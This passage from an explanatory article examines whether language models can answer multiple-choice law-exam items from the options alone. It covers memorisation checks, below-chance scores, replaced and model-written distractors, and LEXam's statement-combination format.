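The models also answered the questions without seeing the options. Models whose answer to an item was closer to the official wording were slightly more likely to choose the correct option for that item when the question was hidden. The link was clearest for GPT-4o. Its reported training data predate the test's publication, so knowledge of the law is a more likely reason than memory of the test.

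These checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of Gemini's score. They do not rule it out, because recognising a familiar answer is easier than reciting a distractor. The checks also did not include GPT-5.6, which scored highest.

### Scores below chance also contain a clue

A score clearly below chance, such as Haiku's 20.4%, means that the model's preferred option is less likely than the others to be the key. A test-taker can use that information, so the low score isn't evidence that the items give nothing away.

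Suppose a model's answer-only accuracy on four-option items is a. A test-taker could find out which option the model prefers, reject it, and guess among the other three. The rejected option is wrong with probability 1 − a, and in that case the guess is right one time in three. The expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1-a}{3}$$

This is more than 25% whenever a is less than 25%. With Haiku's score, the strategy gives 26.5%.

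Ovcharov produced a larger effect by replacing distractors with the correct answers to other questions, much as VCR's makers had done. The replacements came from the same branch of law and were similar in type and length to the originals. On 197 items, Sonnet's answer-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Guessing at random among the options Sonnet did not choose would give 27.7% accuracy.

Ovcharov's claim that the altered set is as exploitable as the original is too strong for the strategy of rejecting the model's choice. That strategy scores 27.7%, only 2.7 points above chance, while Sonnet's original score was 13.6 points above chance. The claim would be closer to the truth on a two-option test, where rejecting the choice of a model that is right 16.8% of the time would give 83.2%.

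However, a test-taker may be able to do more than rule out one option. Replacement answers chosen for their similarity to the question also resembled one another, so the correct answer stood out. A classifier trained on such items could learn to look for the option least like the others, and GoldenSwag may have a similar weakness.

Sonnet also wrote new distractors for 113 items. Its answer-only accuracy was 38.1% with the new distractors and 27.4% with the original ones. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but the result is consistent with a model recognising its own writing. Ovcharov advises test makers not to generate distractors with a model from a family they intend to test.

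### Options that only point to statements

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), another law test, avoids the problem through the form of its options. Its questions come from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Each multiple-choice question lists numbered statements, and each option names a combination of them, such as "i and iii". Only one combination is correct, and a program draws the distractors at random from all the incorrect ones.

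Ovcharov gave GPT-5.6 and Sonnet the options from LEXam's 1,655 four-option items without the questions. Both scored 22.8%. With the questions, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% and Sonnet 64.2%. An option such as "i and iii" only refers to statements in the question, so a model can't tell whether it is correct without seeing them.

Drawing the distractors at random also helps keep guessers from finding the key by comparing the options. If the key were "i and iii" and a test maker wrote each distractor by adding or removing one statement, the distractors might be "i", "iii" and "i, ii and iii". A guesser could then pick the key because it has the most in common with the other options.

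But judging a single statement correctly can be enough to reject several random combinations. Five statements have 32 possible combinations. A model that can reliably judge only one statement can eliminate about half of the options. If it then guesses among the rest, it will be right about 47% of the time on a four-option item, but only 6% when all 32 combinations are options. Fan and colleagues tested seven models on 385 questions with different numbers of options. The score of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32.

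LEXam's low answer-only scores are also less reassuring than they seem, because hiding the question also hides the statements to be judged. Some of these statements may be recognisably true or false without the facts of the case, as some options in the Ukrainian examination are. Testing this would require hiding the facts but leaving the statements visible.

A commonsense test in this format would have the same limitation. A question could list five possible endings to a story and ask which make sense. The options would then contain no clues to the answer, but a clumsy or absurd ending would be as easy to reject in the question as it is among the options.
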